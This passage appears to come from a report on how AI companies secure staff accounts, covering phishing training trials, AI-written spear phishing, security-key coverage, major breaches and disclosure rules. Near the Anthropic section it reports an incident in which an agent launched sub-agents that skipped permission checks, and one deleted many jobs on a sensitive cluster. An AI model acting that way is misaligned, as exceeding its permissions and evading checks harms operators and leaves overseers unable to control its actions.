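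Laboratory studies also tend to favour training. Volunteers may spend 15 minutes on the material, and researchers often test them soon afterwards with a quiz or sample emails. These studies show that people can learn to recognise phishing when they concentrate. At work, people are trying to get through their inboxes, and several of the Swiss interviewees blamed the number of emails they had to handle.

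Ho and colleagues also cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. Incidents are a better measure than clicks because they are what a company cares about. But organisations that spend more on training probably spend more on other defences too, and the study can't separate their effects.

The ETH group's results differ partly because of timing. The 2022 study sent eight emails over 15 months, while the follow-up sent three in six weeks. If a failed test mainly makes someone more alert for a few weeks, the effect would show up only in the shorter study. Monthly tests at San Diego still produced only a small gain. However, the error page shown to the control group may have made some people suspicious and hidden part of the benefit.

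Companies often give more lessons to employees who repeatedly click on test phishing emails. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined how failing one test affects the chance of failing the next, using data on 19,341 university employees across 17 campaigns. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people, but the study estimated that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

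Lesson pages with emotional or rule-of-thumb framing and an explicit request to report suspicious emails brought the increase down to about zero, while marking up the warning signs in the email made it slightly larger. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study doesn't show how these people would have behaved without one. But it gives little reason to send a repeat clicker on another course. A security key and a laptop that runs only approved software would protect that person better.

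### Phishing written by AI

Security courses have long taught people to spot phishing emails by their spelling mistakes and clumsy wording. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that many phishing emails used to have these flaws, but language models write fluent emails that fit the recipient's workplace.

AI also makes personalized messages easier to produce. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a tool that gathered public information about each of 101 participants, used it to write a phishing email and sent the email automatically. Models have improved a great deal since then.

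In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails based on public social media data as more realistic than a comparison set of phishing emails (4.17 versus 3.77 on average). The more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious people found it (correlation −0.49). *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) examined which workplace details make such messages believable. Participants in both studies judged emails for researchers rather than handling their own inboxes, so the results don't measure how many people would click at work.

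The training trials used templates or mass mailings, not emails written for one person, so their click rates may understate what a well-informed attacker could achieve now. It makes more sense to teach staff which requests to refuse, however the message looks. A perfectly written email from someone who knows the recipient's project is still suspicious if it asks the recipient to enter a login code.

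### What staff reports can do

A company doesn't need every employee to recognise a phishing email if one of them reports it quickly. The security team can then delete the other copies, block the fake site and look for people who have already entered their details.

The 2022 ETH study is the best evidence for this. The company involved added a reporting button to its email program, and staff kept using it throughout the 15 months. About 10% of reports on the simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Of all reported emails, 68% were malicious, or 79% if spam counts as a correct report. Software sorted the reports, so the IT department examined only about 1.5 a day by hand. In the last five months, reports uncovered 252 real phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

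Reporting works best against large phishing campaigns. At the ETH partner company, people who used computers for general office work reported 22% of the simulated emails. If 10% of those reports came within five minutes, each recipient had about a 2.2% chance of reporting an email in that time. With 100 recipients acting independently, the chance of at least one report within five minutes is 89% (1 − 0.978¹⁰⁰), but with 10 recipients it is 20%.

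AI may make reporting even less effective. When an employee reported a phishing email, the ETH researchers found the rest of the campaign by searching for similar emails. If an attacker uses a model to write a different message for each employee, the security team will have to match links, senders or attachments instead, and the attacker can vary those too.

It isn't clear that training produces the reports. In Rozema and Davis's trial, neither course significantly increased reporting. The company in the ETH study only added the button and advertised it in its internal news. Lain and colleagues also found that people reported more after hearing that an earlier report was correct, although this comparison partly reflects differences between people who had made a correct report and those who hadn't. A company that wants more reports should start with an obvious button and a quick reply.

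Training is better justified when it covers things staff can't work out for themselves, such as where to report a lost key or what the company's real passkey registration looks like. New employees may also need more help than others. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, they were less than 10% of the workforce during onboarding periods but accounted for about 25% of successful phishing attempts, making them roughly three times as likely as their colleagues to fall for one.

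### A short course for staff with security keys

Once every login requires a security key, a course can drop most of the advice on judging web addresses and spelling. Half an hour at onboarding, part of it spent practising, should be enough for most employees. It should cover these points:

- The employee registers two keys, logs in once with the spare and decides where to keep it. The trainer shows what a genuine registration prompt looks like.
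- Nobody from the company will ask for a code, a recovery phrase or a login without the key. The employee should refuse such a request even if it seems to come from the chief executive.
- The employee should never enter a login code that someone else sent, and should touch the key only for a login or action they have just started.
- If a call or message asks for something unusual, the employee ends the conversation and contacts the person through the staff directory.
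- Before linking an app or an AI agent to company accounts, the employee checks whether the company has approved it.
- The employee practises reporting an email and learns whom to call, at any hour, about a lost laptop, phone or key, or after a mistake.

After that, a ten-minute update when a new kind of attack appears is probably more useful than an hour of the same videos every year. People with riskier jobs need separate practice. Help desk agents should rehearse refusing a caller with a plausible story, and the few people with emergency access to encryption keys should rehearse using it. The trials described here tested general training, so the case for role-specific practice is based on how attacks happen rather than on measured results.

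Employees also have to believe that they can report a mistake without punishment. The 2024 ETH follow-up complicates this view, because a warning copied to the manager reduced repeat failures. But the experiment counted failures in simulations and didn't measure whether people reported real mistakes. In the 2022 study, only 6% of people who fell for a simulated email without getting a lesson reported it immediately. After someone enters their details on a fake site, a delay of a few minutes can determine how much the attacker takes, and fear of a manager is unlikely to make people report sooner.

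A promise not to punish honest mistakes also helps against coercion. RAND describes how an adversary can persuade someone to break a small rule, such as by copying one file, and then threaten to expose them unless they do more. An employee who can safely report the first mistake is much harder to blackmail. The promise should cover mistakes and prompt reporting, but not deliberate theft.

### Measuring reports instead of clicks

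Click rates are a poor target because the security team can lower them by sending emails that are easier to recognize as phishing. In Rozema and Davis's study, 7% of staff clicked on easy emails and 15% on hard ones, as rated on a scale developed by NIST. The rating depends on how many warning signs an email contains and how well its story fits the recipient's work. A company that tracks clicks should at least compare rates for emails of similar difficulty.

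With security keys in place, a click also matters less, though it can still lead to malware or to a device-code login. The company learns more from how quickly it hears about an attack. Rozema and Davis measure this as

lead time = time of first click − time of first report

A positive number means the security team got a warning before anyone clicked. This happened for 9 of the 17 emails that drew both clicks and reports. In those cases, the median lead was about half an hour, enough time to remove an email if removal is mostly automated. The company should also track the share of recipients who report, the share of people who report their own mistakes, and how soon staff report lost devices.

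Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) argues for replacing surprise tests with announced drills, partly because surprise tests generate thousands of needless reports and make employees feel that the security team is tricking them. In an announced drill, the security team sends an email labeled as a phishing drill and asks everyone to report it. Google suggests recording how many people complete the exercise, how soon the first report arrives, and how many reports have arrived after 1, 4, 8 and 24 hours.

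An announced drill is a good way to teach people where the report button is, and it seems to count as an active drill under RAND's SL2 rule. But it can't show whether anyone would notice a real attack, because the email is labeled as a drill. An occasional surprise test is worthwhile for that purpose, if the company publishes results by department and doesn't name the people who clicked. The test can imitate a request that still works against staff with security keys, such as one to enter a login code. Google warns that security teams often have to let test emails past their filters and may forget to remove the exception, which real attackers could then use. Someone should delete the exception the day the test ends.

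## Enforcing the controls on every member of staff

Companies that have bought good controls usually still have some accounts without them. An executive finds the security key awkward, a contractor starts work before a key arrives, or an old application accepts only passwords. An attacker needs just one account and can keep looking for a weak one, so much of the company's risk comes from these accounts.

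### How a small gap becomes a large risk

Coverage is the share of accounts on which a company enforces a control and nobody can skip it. If n members of staff have no such protection, and an attacker has a probability p of taking over each one's account, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of at least one takeover = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an attacker tries to lure all 2,000 employees of a company to a fake login page. Those who must use security keys are safe, because a key won't sign for a fake site. The table shows the attacker's chances of success if each of the other employees has a 5% or a 4% chance of losing their account.

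| Coverage | Staff without a key | Chance of a takeover, p = 5% | Chance of a takeover, p = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 98% | 40 | 87% | 80% |
| 99.8% | 4 | 19% | 15% |

Raising coverage from 90% to 98% means enrolling 160 people and barely lowers the chance, but enrolling the next 36 cuts it from 87% to 19%. Making people more careful does much less. At 98% coverage, cutting p from 5% to 4% still leaves an 80% chance, even though that is about twice the relative improvement that lessons produced in the San Diego trial. To match the effect of enrolling those 36 people, training would have to cut p to about 0.5%.

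The formula assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. In practice, many employees get the same message, so the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose half of all phishing campaigns fool 10% of unprotected staff and the other half fool nobody. The average is still 5%, but the chance of a takeover falls to 49% with 40 unprotected people and 17% with 4. Better coverage then reduces the risk from a single campaign by less. But attackers can try again. Under the original formula, ten independent campaigns against 4 people have the same 87% chance of success as one campaign against 40, so even a small gap is dangerous if the company leaves it open for years.

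The example also assumes that protected accounts can't be taken over. This is roughly right for phishing. If Google's record with keys holds elsewhere, phishing would add at most about a 5% chance of a takeover per year across 2,000 staff. But the assumption is wrong for malware and help desk fraud, which can succeed against staff who have keys.

Finally, the formula covers account takeovers, which don't always lead to losses. If only one in ten of the 40 unprotected accounts gives access to anything valuable, the chance that the attacker takes over at least one of those directly is 19%. However, an attacker can often use a worthless account to reach a valuable one.

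### Microsoft, Change Healthcare and Snowflake

The 2023–24 breach of Microsoft began with an old test account that had no MFA and should have been of no use to an attacker. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) describes how hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service got into it by trying common passwords on a small number of accounts. They made few attempts and routed them through home internet connections to avoid notice.

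From there, the hackers found an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They used it to give mailbox access to applications they had created. They took emails from senior leaders and from cybersecurity and legal staff, at first looking for what Microsoft knew about the hackers themselves. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, about six weeks after it began.

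Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, asked why a test account could reach executives' email and why it had no two-factor login. A second factor would probably have stopped the password guessing, but it was the application's permissions that gave the hackers access to the emails. Microsoft said that if the same team set up the test environment now, mandatory policy would ensure MFA. So the company had a rule for new systems but had not applied it to this old one.

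UnitedHealth Group, a large American health insurer, had a similar gap at a company it had bought, Change Healthcare, which processes payments between insurers, doctors and pharmacies. On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a Change remote-desktop portal that had no MFA, according to testimony by UnitedHealth's chief executive (Witty 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). They moved through Change's systems, copied data, and nine days later encrypted the systems and demanded a ransom. UnitedHealth paid $22 million. The breach put the data of about one in three Americans at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk*.

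UnitedHealth already required MFA throughout the company. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) reports that Change had published articles urging healthcare providers to take security seriously. UnitedHealth had bought Change in 2022, and Fierce Healthcare's *Too big to fail* reports that it was still upgrading Change's systems when the criminals got in. Witty could not explain why the portal lacked MFA. The criminals then spent nine days inside without anyone stopping them, so MFA was not the only safeguard missing.

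Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies, let its customers choose whether to require MFA. From April 2024, criminals logged in to customers' accounts that did not require it. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that, according to the security firm Mandiant, the campaign affected about 165 organisations. Malware had stolen the passwords, in some cases from computers that contractors also used for personal activities. Most of the passwords came from old infections, some dating back to 2020.

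Many customers had not changed these credentials for as long as four years, according to Mandiant's finding quoted by TechTarget. This is good evidence for RAND's scheduled password changes, which would have made most of the stolen passwords useless. NIST's rule of changing passwords after evidence of compromise could also have worked, but someone would have had to look for leaked credentials. The Stack's *Mandiant confirms 165 Snowflake breach victims* reports that at least 79.7% of the accounts had credentials that had already leaked.

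Attackers got into one of Snowflake's own demo accounts, which held no sensitive data, because the account lacked the central login and MFA that protected the company's corporate and production systems.

These cases are famous because the gaps led to disasters, so they can't show how often a gap does no harm. They do show that a company can easily miss a test account, a newly acquired portal or a data service run by a supplier if it checks only whether each employee has a key. The n in the formula should therefore count accounts, including those not assigned to any one person.

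### Voluntary and compulsory adoption

Few people turn on a second factor when it is optional. Twitter reported that 2.3% of its active accounts had one in the second half of 2020. Employees of an AI company would surely do so more often, but the people who volunteer are likely to be the careful ones, which leaves the easier targets unprotected.

Microsoft's figures for its own staff show that a company can get nearly everyone to use phishing-resistant MFA by requiring it. Microsoft began a company-wide security initiative in November 2023. By April 2025, 92% of "employee productivity accounts" used phishing-resistant MFA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reports 92% Adoption Rate for Phishing-Resistant MFA Among Corporate Users*. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the figure at 99.6% of employees and devices in November 2025, and the 2026 edition put it at 99.97%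 of "user/device pairs" in July 2026.

Microsoft described what it was counting differently each time, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but it seems to have taken about 17 months to reach 92% and another 15 to deal with most of the rest. A company that has enrolled the staff who are easy to enroll should expect the remainder to take about as long again.

Even 99.97% coverage can leave a fair number of gaps. Microsoft has more than 200,000 employees, so if each used one device, at least 60 user-device pairs would lack protection, more than the 40 unprotected people at the smaller company with 98% coverage. Microsoft doesn't say what the remaining pairs are, and some may be harmless. But a security team should give managers the number of unprotected accounts as well as the percentage, because the formula depends on the number.

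Practical 365's *Practical Protection* points out that the 92% excluded service accounts and accounts for automated systems, so it might not have covered the test account that the Russian hackers used. Microsoft has also worked on this part of the problem, removing 1.4 million unused applications by July and advising customers to list and classify every tenant (each separate cloud environment they own).

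Requiring training also works, at least in getting people to take it. Microsoft says more than 99% of its full-time employees completed a mandatory course. That figure excludes contractors, and completing a course protects an account much less than a login rule does.

### Which logins need a security key

RAND's SL2 rule on security keys covers only sensitive interactions. For these, staff must use the key each time, or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last used it. The SL2 rule on training covers all employees. Given what the trials found about training, it seems the wrong way round to require training of everyone and security keys, the stronger control, of only some people.

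The narrow rule on keys makes more sense for preventing the theft of weights, the subject of RAND's 2024 study, than for protecting the material in RAND's later report, which is much harder to contain. For that report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts on how to protect the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to run. Such know-how is valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

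Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that this know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of the most important ideas can be explained in a few sentences, and one set of stolen credentials may give access to several places where they are written down. The experts rated social engineering and exposed credentials as feasible routes of attack even for amateurs. At the second of the report's five levels for protecting know-how, the main concern is to avoid overlooking weaknesses that opportunistic attackers could exploit.

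If recruiters and finance staff can search the same chat channels and documents as researchers, an attacker who wants to know how a model was trained could use any of their accounts. Such a company has a strong case for requiring a security key for every login. The report doesn't draw that conclusion itself, and its levels build on the login rules in the 2024 study.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put more weight on compartmentalization, or sharing each piece of research only with the people who need it. This would make many accounts less valuable, which would weaken the case for giving everyone a key. However, sorting years of documents takes time, and researchers will keep discussing their work in the wrong channel. Keys protect those conversations from phishing in the meantime, but they don't prevent careless talk at conferences, bribery or planted employees, which worried the experts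 most.

### Enforcing the rule

At SL3, RAND advises companies to enforce security policies through code wherever they can, instead of relying on people to follow instructions. It cites the millions of emails that people have sent to addresses in Mali, which end in .ml, when they meant to write to the US military, whose addresses end in .mil. For logins, this means that the identity provider refuses anyone who doesn't use an approved method. Administrators can introduce such a rule in five steps:

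1. They list every account, including test, demo and shared accounts and those at outside services. They give each one an owner or disable it.
2. They run the rule in a trial mode, which records the logins it would have refused but lets them through. This reveals forgotten programs and people who have not registered a key.
3. They turn the rule on for one group at a time.
4. They block older login methods. Some old email protocols, for example, accept a password and have no way to ask for a key, so a thief could use them to get round the rule.
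5. Every week, they search the login records for anyone who got in without a key. A successful login is better evidence of a gap than the settings page is of its absence.

Some people will need exceptions, and the number open at any time is the number granted per week multiplied by how many weeks each one lasts. If a company of 2,000 grants 5 a week and each lasts 8 weeks, 40 people are without protection, which is 98% coverage. If each lasts four working days, 4 people are without protection. Shortening exceptions is therefore as useful as refusing most of them, and causes fewer arguments. As with late updates, each exception needs an owner and an end date, and the login system should enforce the end date automatically.

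The company also needs a way back in if an administrator saves a faulty rule, which may lock out everyone, including the people who could fix it. Many companies therefore keep two emergency accounts that are exempt from the central rules. These accounts have full administrative rights, which makes them attractive to attackers. The company can still protect them with security keys by registering keys directly with each account and storing the keys in separate safes. At least one account should log in to the cloud provider directly, in case the identity provider is down. Nobody should use these accounts for ordinary work, any login should trigger an alert, and someone should test them a few times a year.

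Contractors need the same controls as employees. The attacker who breached Uber got in through a contractor's account, and some of the Snowflake passwords were stolen from contractors' computers. The company can issue contractors laptops and security keys, or have them work on a virtual desktop, a computer that runs in the cloud and sends only its screen to the contractor's computer. Microsoft has moved higher-risk users to locked-down virtual desktops. Malware on a contractor's own computer could still record the screen and keystrokes, so anyone who works on research should have a company laptop. If a supplier's staff can reach sensitive material from the supplier's own systems, RAND's SL3 requires the supplier's security to match the company's.

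Executives are well placed to get themselves exempted, and their email is worth stealing, as the Russian hackers showed. Sometimes the reason for an exemption is practical, because an assistant logs in as the executive to handle their mail. The company can instead give the assistant's own account permission to read that mailbox, so the assistant can log in with their own key.

When people leave, closing their central login removes most of their access, but not necessarily their accounts at outside services or the tokens their programs use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts considered former employees a feasible route for attackers of every skill level. Their second level requires prompt removal of access, the return of devices, and confirmation that no company data remains in personal accounts. Contractors are easier to overlook because their departure may not go through the personnel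 department. If their accounts expire by default on the last day of the contract, an administrative mistake locks out someone still working, who will complain, instead of leaving an account open unnoticed.

An acquired company should not be connected to the buyer's systems until its accounts meet the same rules. This may delay the benefits of the purchase, but UnitedHealth's experience suggests the delay is worth it.

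### Costs and objections

The keys are cheap. At an assumed $50 each, two keys for each of 2,000 employees cost $200,000, or $20 per employee a year if they last five years. Support can cost more. If 1% of staff lock themselves out each month and each lose half a day, the company loses 80 working hours a month, about half of a full-time job. Spare keys reduce lockouts, and Google's staff needed less help with keys than with codes.

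A more serious objection is that security teams don't count the time they ask of other people. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argued in 2009 that people are often rational to ignore security advice, because following it takes a little time every day, while the attacks it prevents are rare and may do them little harm. He calculated that an hour of time from every American internet user was worth about $2.6 billion, far more than he thought phishing cost them in a year.

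The same calculation is useful inside a company. A rule that takes each of 2,000 employees one minute per working day uses about 7,700 hours a year, or roughly four full-time jobs. Herley was writing mainly about consumers, whose banks often cover their losses. An AI company suffers both the lost time and the theft, so it has reason to accept more inconvenience than a bank customer would. But its security team may still ask for too much of other teams' time, because it doesn't lose that time itself.

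Herley's argument is a good reason to limit long annual courses and instructions to inspect every web address. It applies much less to security keys, which Google's staff found faster than codes. It is also a reason not to extend RAND's 60-second rule from sensitive interactions to all work.

A company should require phishing-resistant login but, for accessibility, let staff choose among approved methods. Someone who struggles to plug in a tiny key may have no trouble with a laptop's fingerprint reader or a key that they tap against a phone. An employee who can't use any of the standard devices needs a permanent alternative that is equally secure, so that they don't have to renew an exception every month.

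Strict rules can also lead staff to work outside the company's systems. If a researcher can't open a document while travelling, a colleague may send it to their personal email. The company's figures would still show 100% coverage, although the document would now be in an account it doesn't control. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend banning personal email and unmanaged messaging apps for sensitive research. A ban is easier to enforce if the approved alternative works, so the security team should treat each workaround it finds as a sign that the rule may be faulty, as well as a breach of it.

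### One rule for everyone or several tiers

Giving keys only to staff with sensitive access and letting everyone else use codes would save money, but it would leave the staff who use codes open to relay attacks. If 300 of a company's 2,000 employees have sensitive access, the company saves $170,000 by not buying keys for the other 1,700. Even if an attacker had a 0.5% chance of success against each of those 1,700, at least one takeover would be almost certain.

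This arrangement is safe only if an ordinary account can't reach anything valuable, either directly or through another account. To be sure of that, the company needs an accurate list of what every account can reach, and has to update it whenever someone changes jobs or links a new application. Microsoft's test account would have looked safe to leave in the lowest tier. Applying the controls to everyone avoids relying on the list being correct.

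Tiers make more sense for controls that cost a lot of time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity and collaboration. Those who favoured strong security generally accepted that the costs were high, and those who stressed the costs generally accepted that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the price in a given company. Keys at login hardly raise that question, but isolated computers and constant approvals do. A reasonable division would look like this:

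| Control | All staff and contractors | Staff with sensitive access |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Any phishing-resistant method that the company manages | A security key or other device-bound passkey |
| Further touches of the key | Before changing login methods or linking an application | Also before each sensitive action, or after a short interval |
| Permissions | What the person's team needs | Temporary, for a stated task |
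| Replacing lost keys | Spare key, or a video call with a manager | Spare key, or a visit in person |

A company that can't enrol everyone at once should start with the administrators of its identity provider, because an attacker with one of their accounts could change the login rules for everybody else. Staff who can reach model weights or the systems that protect them should come next. The company should also set a deadline for the remaining staff at the start, since it will be tempted to stop once the highest-priority staff have their keys.

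## What AI companies disclose and what rules require

Outsiders can't inspect an AI company's login records, so they rely on what the company publishes and on what auditors and regulators check. The leading companies have published a lot about how they protect model weights, but much less about which staff must use a security key or how many accounts are exempt.

### What Anthropic has published

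Anthropic seems to have given the fullest public account of its staff controls. It set out non-binding plans in October 2024, reported in May 2025 on the controls it had put in place, and has published two risk reports in 2026.

| Control | What Anthropic has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Password managers | Training covers strong passwords (2025 policy) | Whether staff get a manager |
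| Login | MFA with hardware security keys, and single sign-on | Whether every account needs a key, and how staff replace a lost one |
| Sessions | A new login every hour for privileged cloud accounts | Session length for everyone else |
| Devices | Managed laptops that run only approved software | Rules for phones |
| Updates | A plan to restrict devices that lack critical updates (2024) | Deadlines, and the share of devices that meet them |
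| Training | Mandatory and periodic for all employees (2025 policy) | Whether the rule still applies |

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls, some of which limit what an attacker can do with a stolen session. For example, a stolen session on a privileged cloud account lasts an hour at most. Sensitive systems also reject requests from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. This restriction helps against relay attacks and device-code phishing, but not against malware on an employee's laptop already in an approved location.

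Several of the ten controls apply only to model weights or privileged access. For example, only approved devices can log in to systems that contain weights, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the same is true of email and chat. Research ideas may have weaker protection than the weights, or Anthropic may not have described how it protects them.

Anthropic's formal security commitments have become less specific. The baseline standard in its 2025 policy required periodic security training for all employees, access from approved devices, and automatic monitoring of software updates where possible. In February 2026, Anthropic called its earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid". The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, commits the company to protections at least as strong as before. These include "a number of noteworthy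 security controls", but the policy's table of plans doesn't name those controls.

In the policy, Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with what each risk report describes or to track and report noteworthy changes. But staff training and software updates are not among the ten listed controls, so Anthropic could relax either one without contradicting the list.

Anthropic's second risk report came out in August. It again lists ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Readers can't tell whether the rule on security keys has a significant exception. The only redaction marked in the February list was on two-party approval. The additional redactions don't necessarily mean the controls got worse, because Anthropic may have described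 their limits more fully in August.

The incidents in the August report are more informative than the list of controls because they can show gaps in coverage that a list can't. In one incident, an employee whose AI use was not logged by Anthropic gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out from the deletion, not from its monitoring.

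### How two-party approval works

Two-party approval means nobody can access the most sensitive systems alone. In *Frontier Model Security*, a July 2023 post, Anthropic recommended it for all systems used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models (the most capable ones). Anthropic argued that even new AI companies without large budgets can set it up.

By May 2025, Anthropic had automated the procedure for accessing model weights. An employee who needs access logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person has to approve the request when it is made, so even an attacker who controls the employee's computer would need that approval. Access then expires automatically.

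The approving colleague is the weak point, as the contractor was in the Uber breach. If approvers approve 20% of illegitimate requests without checking them, an attacker who tries five colleagues has a 67% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming the decisions are independent. Approvers need to know enough about the requester's work to judge the reason, and they need to receive few enough requests that they still read them. A refused request should alert the security team, to keep the attacker from trying more colleagues.

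An attacker could also try to change the software that enforces the approvals. Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures on every change to its security code and additional reviews of some changes. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, which saves time but makes the review depend partly on a model.

### OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other developers

Yubico quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, as saying that OpenAI has made YubiKeys "a standard part of how we protect OpenAI employees". This is better evidence than the FIDO Alliance's report of the same practice because it comes from the person responsible, but it doesn't establish whether employees can log in another way. OpenAI's rules for its high-risk users are much more precise.

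In its published safety framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate security controls" during development of models that reach its High capability threshold. This passage is quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The framework doesn't settle which baseline security controls OpenAI requires for its staff.

Google and Microsoft have disclosed more about how widely they apply security controls, but Google's statement that it requires all employees to use security keys is eight years old. Neither that statement nor Microsoft's 99.97% figure covers AI research separately.

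Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework recommended security levels defined by RAND, with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. This is clearer than a promise of appropriate security, but it sets a target without measuring the company's actual security. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and make its thresholds measurable.

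Meta and xAI have committed to less. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from hacking as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The Future of Life Institute says Meta has since produced a more detailed framework, but the detail the institute singles out is about identifying risks. In its framework, xAI aims to stop motivated attackers who don't work for a state. An outsider can't tell from these commitments whether a recruiter at either company can log in with a text-message code.

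METR found twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025. None was from mainland China or the European Union, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and France's Mistral were all missing. Stealing the weights of these companies' models would often be pointless because they release many of them, but they still have unreleased models, research and customer data to protect. A thief could reach all of these through a staff account.

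### Practices the industry agrees on

Before hosting the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI developers to publish their safety policies. Security, including the protection of model weights, was one of the nine subjects it asked them to cover. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that responded. Their statements made the companies easier to compare, but they were voluntary and the companies did not have to update them.

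At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish policies on severe risks, and four more joined later. METR found that 11 of the 12 published policies covered the security of model weights. The exception was the policy from Naver, a South Korean company. The count doesn't measure how well the policies address the subject, since a policy with a single sentence about preventing theft counts the same as one that lists ten controls.

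The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives more useful guidance on staff controls in its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices. The brief recommends phishing-resistant MFA, with further protection, such as security keys, for access to more privileged parts of the network. It advises against credentials that never expire. It also recommends requiring two or more administrators for important tasks and patching critical development environments and "the systems that connect to them", which would include researchers' laptops.

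The brief draws on what member companies have published and on discussions with their security experts, so it shows these experts regard phishing-resistant login as ordinary good practice. Members would therefore find it hard to argue that such login is too burdensome. But the forum sets no patching deadlines or coverage targets, and it notes that the recommendations may not apply to every company. The training it recommends covers insider threats, not phishing.

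### What the EU, California and official guidance require

Governments have mostly told AI companies to have adequate security and let them choose the controls. The table compares the main rules and guidance, and includes Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme for organisations of any kind.

| Document | Force | MFA | Updates | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty | Yes, of any type | Regular, no deadline | Insider threats |
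| California's SB 53 | Binding on the largest developers | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Advice | Phishing-resistant | Regular, no deadline | Passwords, phishing and data handling |
| Cyber Essentials | Voluntary, unless a customer requires it | Yes, for cloud services | 14 days for serious flaws | None |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one way to show compliance. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must state which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders.

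The code then lists security measures, which for staff accounts include MFA, strong passwords, limits on account sharing and phishing email filters. It also covers regular updates and independent security reviews. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. Passcodes sent by text message are a form of MFA, so a company could arguably use them to follow this part of the code and still be open to relay attacks. It would be harder to argue that such a login meets the Act's standard of adequate protection, because the industry's forum recommends a more secure method.

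Companies report to the EU's AI Office on how they apply the code, but they are required to publish no more than a summary. The AI Office may learn a good deal about how a company secures its logins that the public does not. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the Act applies to both companies.

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. METR quotes it as requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights, but the law doesn't name any controls. The law also prohibits materially false statements about compliance with the framework.

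Because the law makes the promises in a company's framework enforceable, companies have a reason to make vague ones. If a framework says that every employee must log in with a security key, a single forgotten account could put the company in breach, but almost nothing could breach a promise to use "strong authentication."

Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. California may find it harder to enforce a control that Anthropic describes only in its voluntary documents.

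SB 53 also requires little disclosure about thefts. A developer has to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident if the theft results in death or injury. It would not have to report a spy who copied the weights and used them quietly, or one who took only research documents.

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law lets developers choose how to implement safety measures, and the company has argued against locking in technical approaches that may not make sense later. For example, a law based on the password advice of ten years ago would probably have required regular password changes, which NIST now prohibits in systems that follow its guidelines. A law could instead require companies to report how many accounts a phisher could take over with a relayed code. This requirement would not dictate which product to buy, and it would still make sense when the technology changes.

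American guidance is more specific but not binding on AI companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024 with agencies from Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. It recommends phishing-resistant MFA and training for users, administrators and developers. It is mainly for organisations that run AI systems made by someone else, not for the companies that train the models. CISA's new three-day deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws binds only federal civilian agencies.

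Britain's voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI, published in January 2025, calls for staff training on threats specific to AI. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is stricter about updates than any of the AI documents. It requires certified firms, including small ones, to fix serious flaws within 14 days, whereas neither the EU code nor SB 53 sets a deadline for developers of frontier models.

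### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits show

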